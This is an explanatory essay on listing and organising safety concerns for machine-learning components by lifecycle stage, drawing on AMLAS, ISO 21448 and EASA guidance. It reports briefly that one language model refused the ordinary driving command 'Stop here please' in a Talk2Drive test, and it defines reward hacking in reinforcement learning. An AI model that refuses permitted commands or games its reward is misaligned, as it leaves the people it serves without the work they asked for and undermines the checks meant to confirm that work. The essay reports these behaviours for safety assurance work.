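# Organising machine-learning safety concerns by development lifecycle stage

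## What a safety concern is and what it means for a list to be complete

A safety concern is an underlying source of weakness in a machine-learning component that can contribute to hazardous behaviour of the system around it. One example is training data with too few night-time images. When a learned component does safety-critical work, such as spotting pedestrians or reading medical scans, engineers list the concerns that apply to it and then try to show that they have dealt with each one. Omissions from the list matter because engineers won't mitigate a concern they haven't identified.

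There are two common ways to make a list of safety concerns. A stage-based list goes through the component's lifecycle, the stages of making and running it (scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification, deployment), and identifies what could go wrong at each. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, and ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, both go stage by stage. A property-based list starts from characteristics of learned models, their data and their setting, regardless of stage. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) give a property-based list of fourteen concerns in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*.

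### A detector that misses a stop sign

Suppose a car has to stop at stop signs without a driver's help. A camera films the road, and a detector draws a box around each object in the picture and then labels each box. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the car enters the junction at speed if the detector draws no box around a stop sign. The detector could also label the stop sign as a give-way sign, or put a sign in the wrong place, so that the car brakes hard on a motorway for a sign that applies only to the exit.

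Developers use supervised learning to train a model h to recognise the sign, rather than writing rules for it. They collect n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each an image with its correct label, and assume that some unknown function f links images to labels. Training adjusts the parameters of h to reduce a loss, which measures how far h's outputs are from the labels. A single high-definition frame holds about 6.2 million numbers, so no data set comes close to containing everything the camera might see. The car's safety therefore depends on how h performs on images outside the training set.

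### The chain from concern to hazard

ISO, the international standards body, splits the ways a car's electronics can cause harm between two standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken part or a coding error, that make the system depart from its design. It rests on the assumption that the design itself is safe. But a detector can work exactly as designed and still miss a road sign. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers that case. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, and its scope expressly includes those of AI-based algorithms.

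Here is the chain for one missed sign, adapted from an example by Abrecht and colleagues:

1. Safety concern: the training images include no stop signs like the one at this junction.
2. Functional insufficiency: the trained model does not recognise signs of that design.
3. Triggering condition: the car approaches such a sign.
4. Output insufficiency: the detector reports no stop sign.
5. Hazardous behaviour: the car does not brake.

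ISO's own chain starts at the functional insufficiency. A group at the car-parts maker Bosch added the safety concern, first in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) and then in the 2024 paper.

A functional insufficiency is a weakness in how a component was specified or built. ISO calls the first kind an insufficiency of specification and the second a performance insufficiency. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives an example of each for an object detector: a specified detection range that is wrong for the roads the car will use, and a detection rate that is too low. The public draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021), gives an example even closer to the stop sign, in which a system cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification has gaps. According to the draft, such a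 gap can be known or unknown at any point in the lifecycle.

A triggering condition is a circumstance in the world, such as fog or an unfamiliar sign, that activates the insufficiency. Without one, the insufficiency has no effect, so a car with a serious functional insufficiency can drive for months without incident.

The chain can also break further along. If the model mistakes the unfamiliar sign for another sign that requires stopping, the output is wrong but the car still stops. How long an error lasts also matters. At 50 km/h, a car travels about half a metre between frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera, so missing the sign in one frame usually does no harm, but if the model misses it for two seconds, the car travels about 28 metres. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore argue that engineers should look for hazardous patterns of errors over time rather than treat each error as a hazard.

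The list contains concerns rather than wrong outputs because the same wrong output can have quite different sources. Abrecht and colleagues also describe a detector that misses a stop sign because of an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to fool the model. The source of that error is brittleness, meaning that small changes to the input cause large changes in the output. Collecting pictures of more sign designs would do little about the patch, and training the model to withstand patches would barely help it recognise the unfamiliar sign.

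Anyone drawing up a list has to work with definitions that are circular and may change. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that ISO defines triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies by their contribution to hazardous behaviour, but defines hazardous behaviour only through those same terms. They propose to start from harm and build the other definitions on it, which seems right. The wording may change anyway, as the project entry for the next edition of ISO's *Road vehicles* shows that study of a working draft began on 3 July 2026.

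The term "safety concern" is also not clear-cut, because Willers and colleagues use it for both direct causes of a functional insufficiency and black-box traits that make safety hard to assess. The difficulty of explaining how a neural network reaches its output is a black-box trait. It makes it harder to find out that the detector will miss the sign, but it doesn't cause the miss. An engineer who traces causes back from the missed sign could therefore easily never identify it.

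### The conditions a list is for

A list of safety concerns can be complete only for a particular component under particular conditions. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which engineers design it to operate. The automotive industry usually uses the definition from SAE International, an engineering society, which covers environment, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. For the stop-sign car, the ODD might be city streets in one country, day and night, without snow.

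The ODD decides which concerns apply. If the car never drives in snow, a lack of snowy training images is no concern, but something has to keep the car out of the snow. As Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, a human pilot is supposed to avoid extreme weather, but a driverless car has to enforce its own limits and respond safely when conditions change on the way. They mention one driving-automation system whose collisions with emergency vehicles included at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and a death. The system was eventually recalled, though not for a reproducible defect. The common theme was that nothing enforced the ODD and checks on whether the driver was paying attention were weak. Being outside the ODD is therefore a good reason to remove a concern from the list only if somebody can say what keeps the vehicle within it.

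An ODD is also coarse, because people write it in terms such as "rain" and "junction", while the detector works on pixels. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine every property of the world that affects the model. Two streets can fit the same ODD description and still look different enough for the detector to work on one and fail on the other.

### Safety cases and argument patterns

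The list does its work inside a safety case. The definition in a British defence standard, which UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* reproduces, is a structured argument, with a body of evidence behind it, that makes a compelling, comprehensible and valid case for a system's safety in a given application and operating environment. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club in Britain, sets out the notation. A diagram for the stop-sign detector might have these parts:

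| Element | What it holds | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim (or goal) | A statement the argument has to establish | The detector reports stop signs early enough for the car to stop, throughout the ODD |
| Strategy | The way a claim divides into smaller claims | Argue over each concern on the list |
| Context | Definitions and scope | The ODD document and the list of concerns |
| Assumption | A statement the argument uses but does not support | The camera and brakes have no hardware faults |
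| Justification | A reason for choosing the strategy | Each concern needs its own mitigation |
| Evidence (or solution) | A reference to the material that supports a claim | The report on tests with foggy images |

An argument pattern is a reusable template for part of such a case. It keeps the argument's structure and replaces the particulars with blanks, which Paterson and colleagues mark with curly brackets, as in "{component} reports {object} early enough for {action}, throughout {ODD}". Patterns save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues also warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

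The list of concerns appears in the table under context, where an omission can go unnoticed. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses an insulin pump as an example. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the strategy is to argue over the "identified credible hazards", which the context defines as those in the hazard log. The claims beneath cover low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. If electric shock were also a credible hazard but nobody had logged it, every claim below the top could have excellent evidence and the diagram would have no visible gap, yet the pump could still electrocute someone.

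Hawkins is aware of this. He wants the argument to show that all the hazards have been identified, and under his method the people writing the argument must stop after each round to look for challenges to it. He has in mind a Nimrod aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, wrote that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

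### Three things "complete" can mean

A team that calls its list of concerns complete may be making any of three claims. In these claims, L denotes the list, S the set of lifecycle stages, and A the set of concerns that apply to this component in this ODD, including those nobody has named yet.

- **Complete placement:** every concern in L has at least one stage in S to which somebody has assigned it.
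- **Complete examination:** somebody has asked, at every stage in S, what could go wrong there.
- **Complete coverage:** every concern in A is also in L.

People slide between these all the time. A toy list shows why they shouldn't. A team takes the stop-sign detector through six stages and writes down one concern at each:

| Stage | Concern on the list |
|---|---|
| Scoping | The ODD document does not mention roadworks |
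| Requirements | The required detection range is too short for wet roads |
| Data | Few training images show fog |
| Learning | The loss gives a missed stop sign and a missed parking sign equal weight |
| Verification | The test images come from the same streets as the training images |
| Deployment | The camera lens ages and the picture loses contrast |

Placement is complete because all six concerns have a stage, and examination is complete because the question for every stage was asked. But suppose eight concerns apply. The two missing from the list are that no training image shows a stop sign on the folding arm of a school bus, and that the detector gives high confidence scores to things unlike anything in its training data. Coverage is then six of eight, or 75%, and the car may drive past a school bus as children get off.

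The school-bus concern belongs to the data stage. The team considered that stage but identified only fog as a concern and marked the stage complete, so adding a seventh stage to the table wouldn't have helped.

Coverage differs from placement and examination because only its definition refers to A. Anyone can check placement and examination from the team's documents, but coverage depends on the detector and the roads, and outside a toy example nobody knows the total number of concerns. Complete examination implies complete coverage only if every concern in A would become visible at some stage and whoever asks the question at that stage will find it. Both conditions are substantial claims about the method and the people using it. Complete coverage doesn't guarantee placement either, since an unsorted list of all eight concerns would have complete coverage but no placement.

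ISO 21448 allows for incomplete coverage. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers must show before release that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable, and must keep monitoring vehicles on the road afterwards. This is sensible, because Abrecht and colleagues are surely right that nobody can anticipate every rare case in an open world. But a list of concerns should still include those a competent team could have found quickly, rather than leaving them to the allowance for unknown scenarios.

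### Organising a list and deriving one

Organising a list means placing concerns that somebody already has under headings, while deriving a list means following a procedure that finds concerns nobody had at the start. A reader of the finished toy table couldn't tell which the team had done. The team might have spent a week questioning each stage, or it might have copied six items from a published paper and put one in each row.

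Abrecht and colleagues sort their concerns into four categories partly so that the right teams in a company can take charge of them, and a concern with an owner is more likely to get fixed. But sorting adds nothing to A ∩ L, the set of applicable concerns that the list contains; only deriving concerns can add to it. A fair test of any procedure is to give it to competent engineers without an existing list and see which concerns they find. For the lifecycle stages, the question is whether asking what could go wrong at each one would have led the team to the school bus, or would only have told them which stage to list it under once somebody had thought of it.

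## Choosing the lifecycle stages

A team has to decide what the lifecycle stages are before it can ask what could go wrong at each one. Published methods divide the lifecycle into four to nine stages. The choice matters because people easily skip questions about work that has no stage of its own.

### Four published divisions

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the lifecycle into four stages and surveys ways of producing evidence that machine learning is safe enough for its intended use. AMLAS, which grew out of that paper, keeps the four stages and adds scoping and requirements before them. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) sorts "AI hazards", which correspond roughly to safety concerns, into five stages.

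The longest list of stages comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Engineers often draw development as a V, with the left arm running down from requirements to building and the right arm running up through testing. In a 2020 project, EASA adapted the V into a W for machine learning. The first half of the W covers data, training and a check of the trained model, and the second half covers putting that model onto its final hardware and testing it again. EASA (2021) reproduces the original diagram, which has nine steps for the machine-learning component.

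| Division | Stages | What it exposes | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashmore and colleagues | Data management; model learning; model verification; model deployment | Weaknesses in the data, as a product in its own right | Wrong requirements, which arrive from outside |
| AMLAS | Scoping; requirements; data management; model learning; model verification; model deployment | Wrong requirements, and errors in turning them into scores for a model | Changes after release, which fall under deployment |
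| Schnitzer and colleagues | Scoping; data collection and preparation; modelling; evaluation and deployment; monitoring and maintenance | Changes after release | Changes to the model between evaluation and deployment |
| EASA, original W | Requirements management; data management; learning process management; model training; learning process verification; model implementation; inference model verification and integration; independent data and learning verification; requirements verification | Differences between the trained model and the one that runs in the aircraft | Operation, which comes after the last step |

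EASA has since updated the W. It published Issue 02 of its machine-learning concept paper in March 2024 and took comments on a proposed Issue 03 until 12 August (EASA, 2026). A team working towards EASA approval should follow the steps in the newest issue.

The binding rules are not yet in place. The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), and a second will apply it to the separate aviation domains. Even once the rules are in force, a team using the W will have to decide for itself how to apply it. Werner (2026) points out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools and processes for reaching them.

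### What a missing or merged stage costs

Suppose the requirements document for the stop-sign car specifies detection at 80 metres, and the car travels at 90 km/h. If it takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², it stops in about 70 metres. On a wet road, where it brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs about 103 metres. The requirement is wrong, but the team collects images of signs up to 80 metres away, trains and tests the detector on them, and the detector passes.

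Under the four-stage division, the team could answer the question for every stage without ever asking whether 80 metres is enough. Ashmore and colleagues warn, under verification, that a misunderstood requirement can spoil both the data and the loss function, and they want somebody independent to consider the requirements. But a team that works through the stages in order reaches that warning after it has collected the data and trained the model, whereas in AMLAS the question about the requirement comes first.

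AMLAS also separates the safety requirement from its translation into machine-learning terms, because the translation can be wrong even when the requirement is right. For example, a requirement may limit the error in a sign's position in metres, while the usual score for a detector measures how much the predicted and labelled boxes overlap in the image.

Schnitzer and colleagues merge evaluation with deployment because developers evaluate continuously and hazards often emerge in the last evaluation before release. This describes the work fairly, but the model can change after that evaluation. Engineers often store a network's parameters at lower precision (quantisation) so that it fits on a car's small computer. Paterson and colleagues note that this can make the detector worse, and they would rerun the verification on the deployment hardware. With a merged stage, a team could present test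 results from before quantisation and do no further testing. EASA's W has separate steps for verifying the trained model and the version that will run, which makes it harder to substitute old results for new ones.

The five-stage division handles the end of the lifecycle better. Its last stage covers data drift, the gradual change of a model's inputs away from its training data. AMLAS and Ashmore and colleagues also cover monitoring, but as part of deployment, which the integration team may well mark complete on the day of release. Somebody still needs to be looking for concerns that arise later, such as a new design of stop sign introduced two years after release.

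### Property lists inside the stages

Ashmore and colleagues define desired qualities, which they call desiderata, for the output of each stage. The three stages that lead to a verified model have eleven desiderata in total. The last column of the table shows how the stop-sign detector might fall short of each one.

| Stage | Desired quality | Meaning | A shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Relevant | The data match the intended behaviour in the intended setting | The signs are German and the car drives in Britain |
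| Data | Complete | Suitable features and combinations of features appear across the possible inputs | No image shows a stop sign in fog at night |
| Data | Balanced | Classes and features have suitable numbers of samples | Speed-limit signs outnumber stop signs by 100 to 1 |
| Data | Accurate | Measurements and labels reflect the world | Labellers skipped half-hidden signs |
| Learning | Performant | The model scores well on measures that suit the system | Average accuracy is high, but the model often misses stop signs |
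| Learning | Robust | The model works on inputs that differ from the training data | Reflections from a flooded road confuse it |
| Learning | Reusable | The model, or part of it, can serve in another system | A new camera forces the team to start again |
| Learning | Interpretable | The model yields material that helps people analyse its outputs | Nobody can tell why it missed a sign |
| Verification | Comprehensive | The checks cover all requirements, operating conditions and earlier qualities | No test takes place at dusk |
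| Verification | Contextually relevant | The checks correspond to meaningful features of the system's setting | Tests vary image contrast but not the weather |
| Verification | Comprehensible | The people who need the results can understand them | The report gives an error rate but not which signs failed |

This list, from a paper about the lifecycle, consists of properties sorted by stage. The properties prompt more specific questions than the stage names do. In the toy example, the team asked "What could go wrong with the data?" and thought only of fog. To ask whether the data are complete, the team has to consider what the data should contain.

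Ashmore and colleagues break that question down further. Among the inputs a model can accept, they distinguish those it should expect in its intended setting, those it may receive when another part of the system fails, and those an attacker may send. A fly on the camera lens belongs to the intended setting, while a cracked lens is a failure. A team that went through the expected inputs, asking where stop signs appear and on what, would have a reasonable chance of thinking of the folding arm on a school bus. The team could still miss it, since the survey lists measuring completeness over the operating domain as an open problem.

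The other concern missing from the toy list was a model's high confidence on inputs unlike its training data. None of the eleven names directly refers to it. The survey discusses ways to estimate how certain a model is of a particular output, but under "performant", where a reader with only the names probably wouldn't look. So the team can use the stages to decide when to ask, but what it finds depends a good deal on which qualities the list includes.

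### Models made by somebody else

All four divisions fit best when one organisation collects the data, trains the model and deploys it. But often the team starts from a model that somebody else has trained. Reusing such a model for a new task is called transfer learning, which Ashmore and colleagues place under model learning. In Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example, the team starts from a network used in an autonomous truck because the driving scenes are similar.

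The truck's training images never pass through the car team's data stage, so the team can examine every image it collected and still learn nothing about the ones that shaped most of the network. Ashmore and colleagues warn that transfer learning can carry over faults from the old setting, and that evidence about the old model applies to the new one only if the assumptions behind it still hold. Assumptions about camera height, for example, may not hold, because a truck's camera sits higher than a car's. The reused model needs at least its own entry on the list of stages, with questions about where it came from and what its makers assumed.

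Large language models are a more extreme case. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) consider proposals to let such models help control cars. An AI company trains the model for general use, and the carmaker has no say over the data or the training, so the paper's safety argument has no data or learning stage. It addresses misaligned behaviour through model selection, evaluation of the selected model, and guardrails around it. The argument covers only one hazardous event, delayed steering, and Feakins and colleagues mark parts of it as incomplete because they don't know how a safety monitor would work. It therefore only partly replaces a lifecycle, but it places the safety questions at stages where a carmaker can answer them.

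They tried this on Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which speech-recognition software transcribes a driver's command and a language model picks the script that carries it out. They spoke 30 commands, ten each for highways, intersections and parking, to versions of the system built on four language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the command "Stop here please". Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 17.5 seconds on average to respond, and 103 seconds at its slowest. A car at 50 km/h travels about 243 metres in 17.5 seconds. The full systems built on the other three models averaged between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds.

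Feakins and colleagues claim only that such failures can happen, which is enough for drawing up a list. Their experiment can't support a ranking of the models, because the commands were live speech and each model therefore worked from different transcripts. The rule-based baseline is also a poor comparison, since it translates "Please speed up" into a lane change to the left. All four models now have successors, which may well be faster.

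The refusal shows why the change of stages is useful. The carmaker can't inspect the AI company's training, where the cause lies, but it can discover the refusal by evaluating the model with ordinary driving commands. Another failure arose between two components. In one run, the speech recogniser produced no text for the command to slow down and move to the right lane, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left. A team that examined only the language model could easily miss this failure.

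If selection replaces the data and learning stages, the carmaker can no longer use the training data to argue that the model is safe. It has to rely on how the model behaves in tests and on the system around it. A concern that would be plain in the data, such as a rare road situation that never appears there, will be found only if somebody thinks to test for it.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model (called an agent) learns by acting in an environment, often a simulated one, and receiving a reward for good results. It needs no fixed set of labelled examples. Ashmore and colleagues say their lifecycle covers this type of learning, and their data stage allows for data from a simulator. But an engineer working through a stage called "data management" would be unlikely to think of examining the reward.

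The reward is a common source of problems. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) describes reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designers didn't intend, often without doing the task. It also describes an agent that seems to have learned to reach a goal square on a grid but has instead learned to go to green squares, because the goal was green in training. In this case the weakness is in the training environment. It seems sensible to give the reward and the environment their own stage, between requirements and learning, and to ask there whether the reward expresses the requirement and whether the agent could earn it without meeting the requirement.

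AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, and Paterson and colleagues leave its extension to reinforcement learning for future work. However, they describe how Festor and colleagues applied it to the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Scoping and requirements were the hard part, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model's recommendations could lead to them. They then turned the results into safety requirements and constraints, some of which applied to the learning itself. The six stages were usable, but one application that depended so much on the people involved is weak evidence that the stages suit reinforcement learning in general.

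EASA's guidance has only recently come this far. Reinforcement learning is one of the techniques that the proposed Issue 03 adds.

### Updates after release

Ashmore and colleagues treat updating as an activity within deployment, and in AMLAS the deployment stage applies again to each update. This may be enough for a new chip or software library, but retraining a model also changes its data and parameters. The safe rule is to go back to the earliest stage whose output has changed and work forward from there. A team that adds training images goes back to the data stage, and a team that extends the ODD to another country goes back to scoping.

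The rule fails for a model that keeps learning while in use, which Ashmore and colleagues call online learning. Such a model goes from learning to operation without a pause for verification. The team has to decide in advance how far the model may change and what will stop it, and the lifecycle needs a stage where somebody examines those limits.

Operation can also reveal concerns that earlier stages missed. Paterson and colleagues mention a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer, already in clinical use. Its users found a hazardous condition that the design stages had not identified, in which the system classifies a cancer correctly but marks too little on its map of the tissue. This led the safety team to re-evaluate its original hazard analysis, which belongs to the first stage of AMLAS. A division that treats operation as the final stage has no obvious way to feed such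 a finding back into earlier stages.

### Criteria for choosing

No division suits every project, so a team should fit the stages to its own work. Three things are worth finding out first.

The choice of stages depends partly on who does the work. Each stage needs somebody who can answer its question, and when a stage covers two groups' work, usually only one of them answers. If "modelling" includes labelling, for example, the question goes to engineers who may never have read the labelling instructions. A buyer also needs different stages from a developer. Ellis and colleagues group assurance methods under development, acquisition and sustainment, which suits an organisation that tests and runs systems it didn't build.

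Stage boundaries can also be set where evidence is produced. Ashmore and colleagues define each stage by its inputs and outputs. Data management, for instance, produces one data set for the developers and a separate one for independent verification. Each stage should end with something a reviewer can examine, such as a requirements document, a trained model or a monitoring log. If the model changes form, as it does in quantisation, the new form should have its own stage because the old evidence may no longer apply.

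Finally, the team should look for points where one group hands work to another. Each group makes assumptions about what the other has done and may not have written them down. The missing transcript in the Talk2Drive test is a concern of this kind, and so is the height of the truck's camera. It helps to ask the people in each group, separately, what they are assuming.

For a stop-sign detector that starts from the truck's network, this gives eight stages: scoping, requirements, choice of the existing network, data, learning, verification, conversion and integration, and operation with updates. A small team that does its own labelling and training could merge the data and learning stages, as long as it still reviews the data set before training begins.

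## Deriving concerns with AMLAS

Once a team has chosen its lifecycle stages, it needs a more specific question to ask at each one than "What could go wrong?" AMLAS can help, although its purpose is to produce a safety case for a machine-learning component. Each of its six stages has an argument pattern containing claims that must hold for the component to be safe. Any of those claims could be false, so a team can start from them when looking for concerns.

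### The six stages and their claims

*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues) describes a five-stage forerunner of AMLAS. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the full method, with six stages and 17 activities. The 2025 journal article by Paterson and colleagues lists 18 activities. The table follows the 2025 article.

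| Stage | Main inputs | Activities | Main outputs | Central claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the environment, system and component | 1. Define the scope of assurance; 2. Fill in the scoping argument | Safety requirements for the component | The component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment (G1.1) |
| Requirements | The component's safety requirements; environment and system descriptions | 3. Develop machine-learning safety requirements; 4. Validate them; 5. Fill in the requirements argument | Machine-learning safety requirements; validation results | The model, as developed, satisfies the component's safety requirements (G2.1) |
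| Data management | Machine-learning safety requirements | 6. Define data requirements; 7. Generate data; 8. Validate data; 9. Fill in the data argument | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; validation results | The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient (G3.1) |
| Model learning | Machine-learning safety requirements; development data; internal test data | 10. Create a model; 11. Test it; 12. Fill in the learning argument | The model; a development log; internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient (G4.1) |
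| Model verification | Machine-learning safety requirements; verification data; the model | 13. Verify the model; 14. Fill in the verification argument | Verification results; justification of the verification data | The model satisfies each machine-learning safety requirement (G5.1) |
| Model deployment | The model; environment and system descriptions; platform specification | 15. Record deployment assumptions; 16. Validate the platform; 17. Test the integration; 18. Fill in the deployment argument | Assumptions log; platform validation report; integration test results | The component still satisfies its safety requirements once it is part of the system (G6.1) |

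The labels come from the patterns, where G marks a goal, or claim, A an assumption and J a justification. Twelve of the eighteen activities produce requirements, data, models and test results. The other six, one at the end of each stage, turn these into an argument by filling in the pattern with details of the actual component.

The six patterns form a single argument. The top claim, G1.1, divides into parts about development and deployment. The development part runs through the machine-learning requirements to G5.1, which the team has to support separately for each requirement with tests, mathematical proof or both. The data and learning patterns attach to the side of this chain and give reasons to trust the data and model it refers to.

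The two versions differ most at deployment. Under the 2021 version, the team had to predict erroneous inputs to the model and erroneous outputs from it, record them in a log, and show that the system could tolerate them. The 2025 version replaces this with a log of deployment assumptions, such as the hardware the model will run on and the inputs it will receive. Anyone drawing up a list of concerns would benefit from keeping both logs, because the 2021 log is the closest thing in AMLAS to such a list.

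### Turning claims into concerns

AMLAS provides argument patterns rather than a catalogue of things that go wrong. Picardi and colleagues explain that a pattern gives the types of claim a convincing argument needs but doesn't, on its own, specify the evidence for a particular system. For example, the data pattern includes a claim that the data meet the completeness requirements, but it has no entry for specific concerns such as fog or school buses.

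A team can derive concerns from a claim by asking how it could be false, and then how it could be false even though the evidence for it looks good. This is an interpretation of AMLAS, as neither version describes it as a way to derive concerns. But safety engineers already challenge arguments similarly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021) includes generic templates for "argument defeaters", reasons why an argument might fail. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which covers driving models that combine vision, language and action, mentions attempts to generate defeaters with large language models.

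Several examples in the 2021 guidance involve a detector for pedestrians at road crossings, and they provide enough material to try the two questions at every stage.

At the scoping stage, the detector's requirement is to identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. G1.1 is the claim that the detector meets its requirements. The concern is that the requirement leaves out people who cross elsewhere, so the detector could meet it perfectly and still endanger someone who steps out from between parked cars 20 metres before the crossing.

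Engineers then translate the requirement into terms that suit a model. At a minimum, they write requirements for the model's performance and for its robustness to inputs that differ from its training data. Claim G2.3 is that this translation is valid. One example requirement in the guidance allows a position error of 5 pixels, and another allows 50 centimetres. Suppose a team treats these as equivalent. Its camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of about 1,670 pixels, and the car works out a pedestrian's distance from where their feet appear in the image. At a distance of d metres, the feet are 1,670 × 1.5 / d pixels below the horizon, which is about 50 pixels at 50 metres. An error of 5 pixels then puts the pedestrian at about 46 or 56 metres. At 10 metres, the same error is only 20 centimetres. The pixel requirement is therefore strict enough at 10 metres but about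 ten times too loose at 50 metres, where the car has to start reacting.

For the data stage, Hawkins and colleagues consider reusing JAAD, a public data set of pedestrians. It has extensive labels and many poses but a limited range of crossing types. G3.1, the claim that the data are sufficient, could therefore be false for a city whose crossings look different, and a report on the quality of the labels wouldn't reveal this problem.

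The second question is more useful at the learning stage. Dangerous situations are hard to film on real roads, so a team may get most of its images of them from a simulator. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a model can fit the flaws in simulated images instead of the features that make a situation dangerous. If the internal test images come from the same simulator, the model will pass (G4.2), and the team won't find out that it fails to recognise a real child running into the road.

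Verification can also mislead in another way. A team might prove that the model's output for a given image stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such a proof, even if correct, is little help in judging how the model copes with rain. The concern is that the detector's behaviour in rain remains unknown despite the proof.

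At deployment, G6.4 is the claim that the team has an acceptable way to manage broken assumptions. The guidance gives the example of a car whose detector assumes daylight and which hands control back to the driver when the light falls below a set level. But a car entering an unlit tunnel goes from daylight to darkness in a second or two, and a driver who wasn't paying attention may need longer to take over.

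None of these six concerns appears in the patterns. The claims narrowed the search, but identifying the tunnel and the parked cars required knowledge of driving.

AMLAS has rules about gaps in assurance, most of which apply to gaps the team already knows about. If the data fall short of a data requirement, the team has to justify the discrepancy. If some combinations of conditions have no images, the team should identify them and explain why this isn't a problem. Some of the component's requirements can't be fully expressed as requirements on a model. Response time, for instance, also depends on the hardware. The team has to say which requirements these are and leave them to the safety process for the whole system. AMLAS also leaves teams to work out how to support two claims, that the test platform represents the real one (G5.6) and that the mathematical model used in a proof represents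 the learned model and its environment (G5.8). Both claims are therefore good places to look for concerns.

One rule does require a search for new problems. During the requirements stage, the team must analyse the safety of the model's outputs in detail, which "may identify new failure modes", and feed the results back into the analysis of the whole system. The article's account of that stage leaves out this rule, so a team working from the article alone could easily skip the analysis.

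### The four data criteria

The data requirements in AMLAS have to cover relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. These four qualities come from the survey by Ashmore and colleagues, who drew them from the research literature up to 2019 rather than from a hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues list as an open question how to justify the qualities from a safety perspective.

Relevance depends on the system as well as the place. Drone pictures of the right streets would be irrelevant to a car's detector because the viewpoint is wrong. Ashmore and colleagues also describe a less obvious problem called data leakage, in which the training data include information that the deployed system won't have. In their example, patients who already have a diagnosis have distinctive identifiers, so a model can learn to "diagnose" the disease from the identifier. An expert who checked the scans one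 at a time could miss this problem because each scan could still seem relevant.

Accuracy covers both measurements and labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images by Krause and colleagues, in which three specialists labelled the images first by majority vote and then by adjudication. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the adjudicated labels. Some cases have no obvious right answer, such as a person walking astride a bicycle, who could count as a pedestrian or a cyclist. A labelling rule can also contain a safety decision. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of skin-lesion images that at least three experts must check and should label as cancerous if in doubt. This should lead to fewer missed cancers but more false alarms, so whoever is responsible for that trade-off ought to approve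 the rule.

Balance applies to features as well as classes. The guidance mentions DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure, whose training data were 93.6% from male patients. Such a data set could contain equal numbers of patients with and without kidney failure and still be badly unbalanced by sex. Picardi and colleagues give an example in which pedestrians pushing bicycles had caused earlier system failures, so the team requires enough images of them. The team learned of this need from the failures and used the balance criterion to record it as a requirement.

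Completeness is the hardest to check, because the team has to compare the data with the world, whereas it can check balance by counting what is in the data set. Completeness is also narrower in AMLAS than in the survey. The survey includes inputs caused by failures and attacks, whereas Paterson and colleagues consider only how well the data reflect the robustness requirements from the previous stage, which means the features that somebody listed there. Their list for the stop-sign detector has rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs, but not what the sign is attached to. A data set could therefore pass the completeness check without any stop signs on the arms of school buses, one of the two concerns that the team in the toy example missed.

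Each feature added to the list multiplies the number of combinations to cover. In an example from the 2021 guidance, a system distinguishes 43 classes of road sign at 7 times of day, in 7 kinds of weather and with 8 levels of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Adding a feature for what the sign is attached to, with four possible values, would raise this to 67,424. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems can't cover every combination. But the rapid growth gives a team a reason to keep the list short, and a shorter list makes the same data look more complete.

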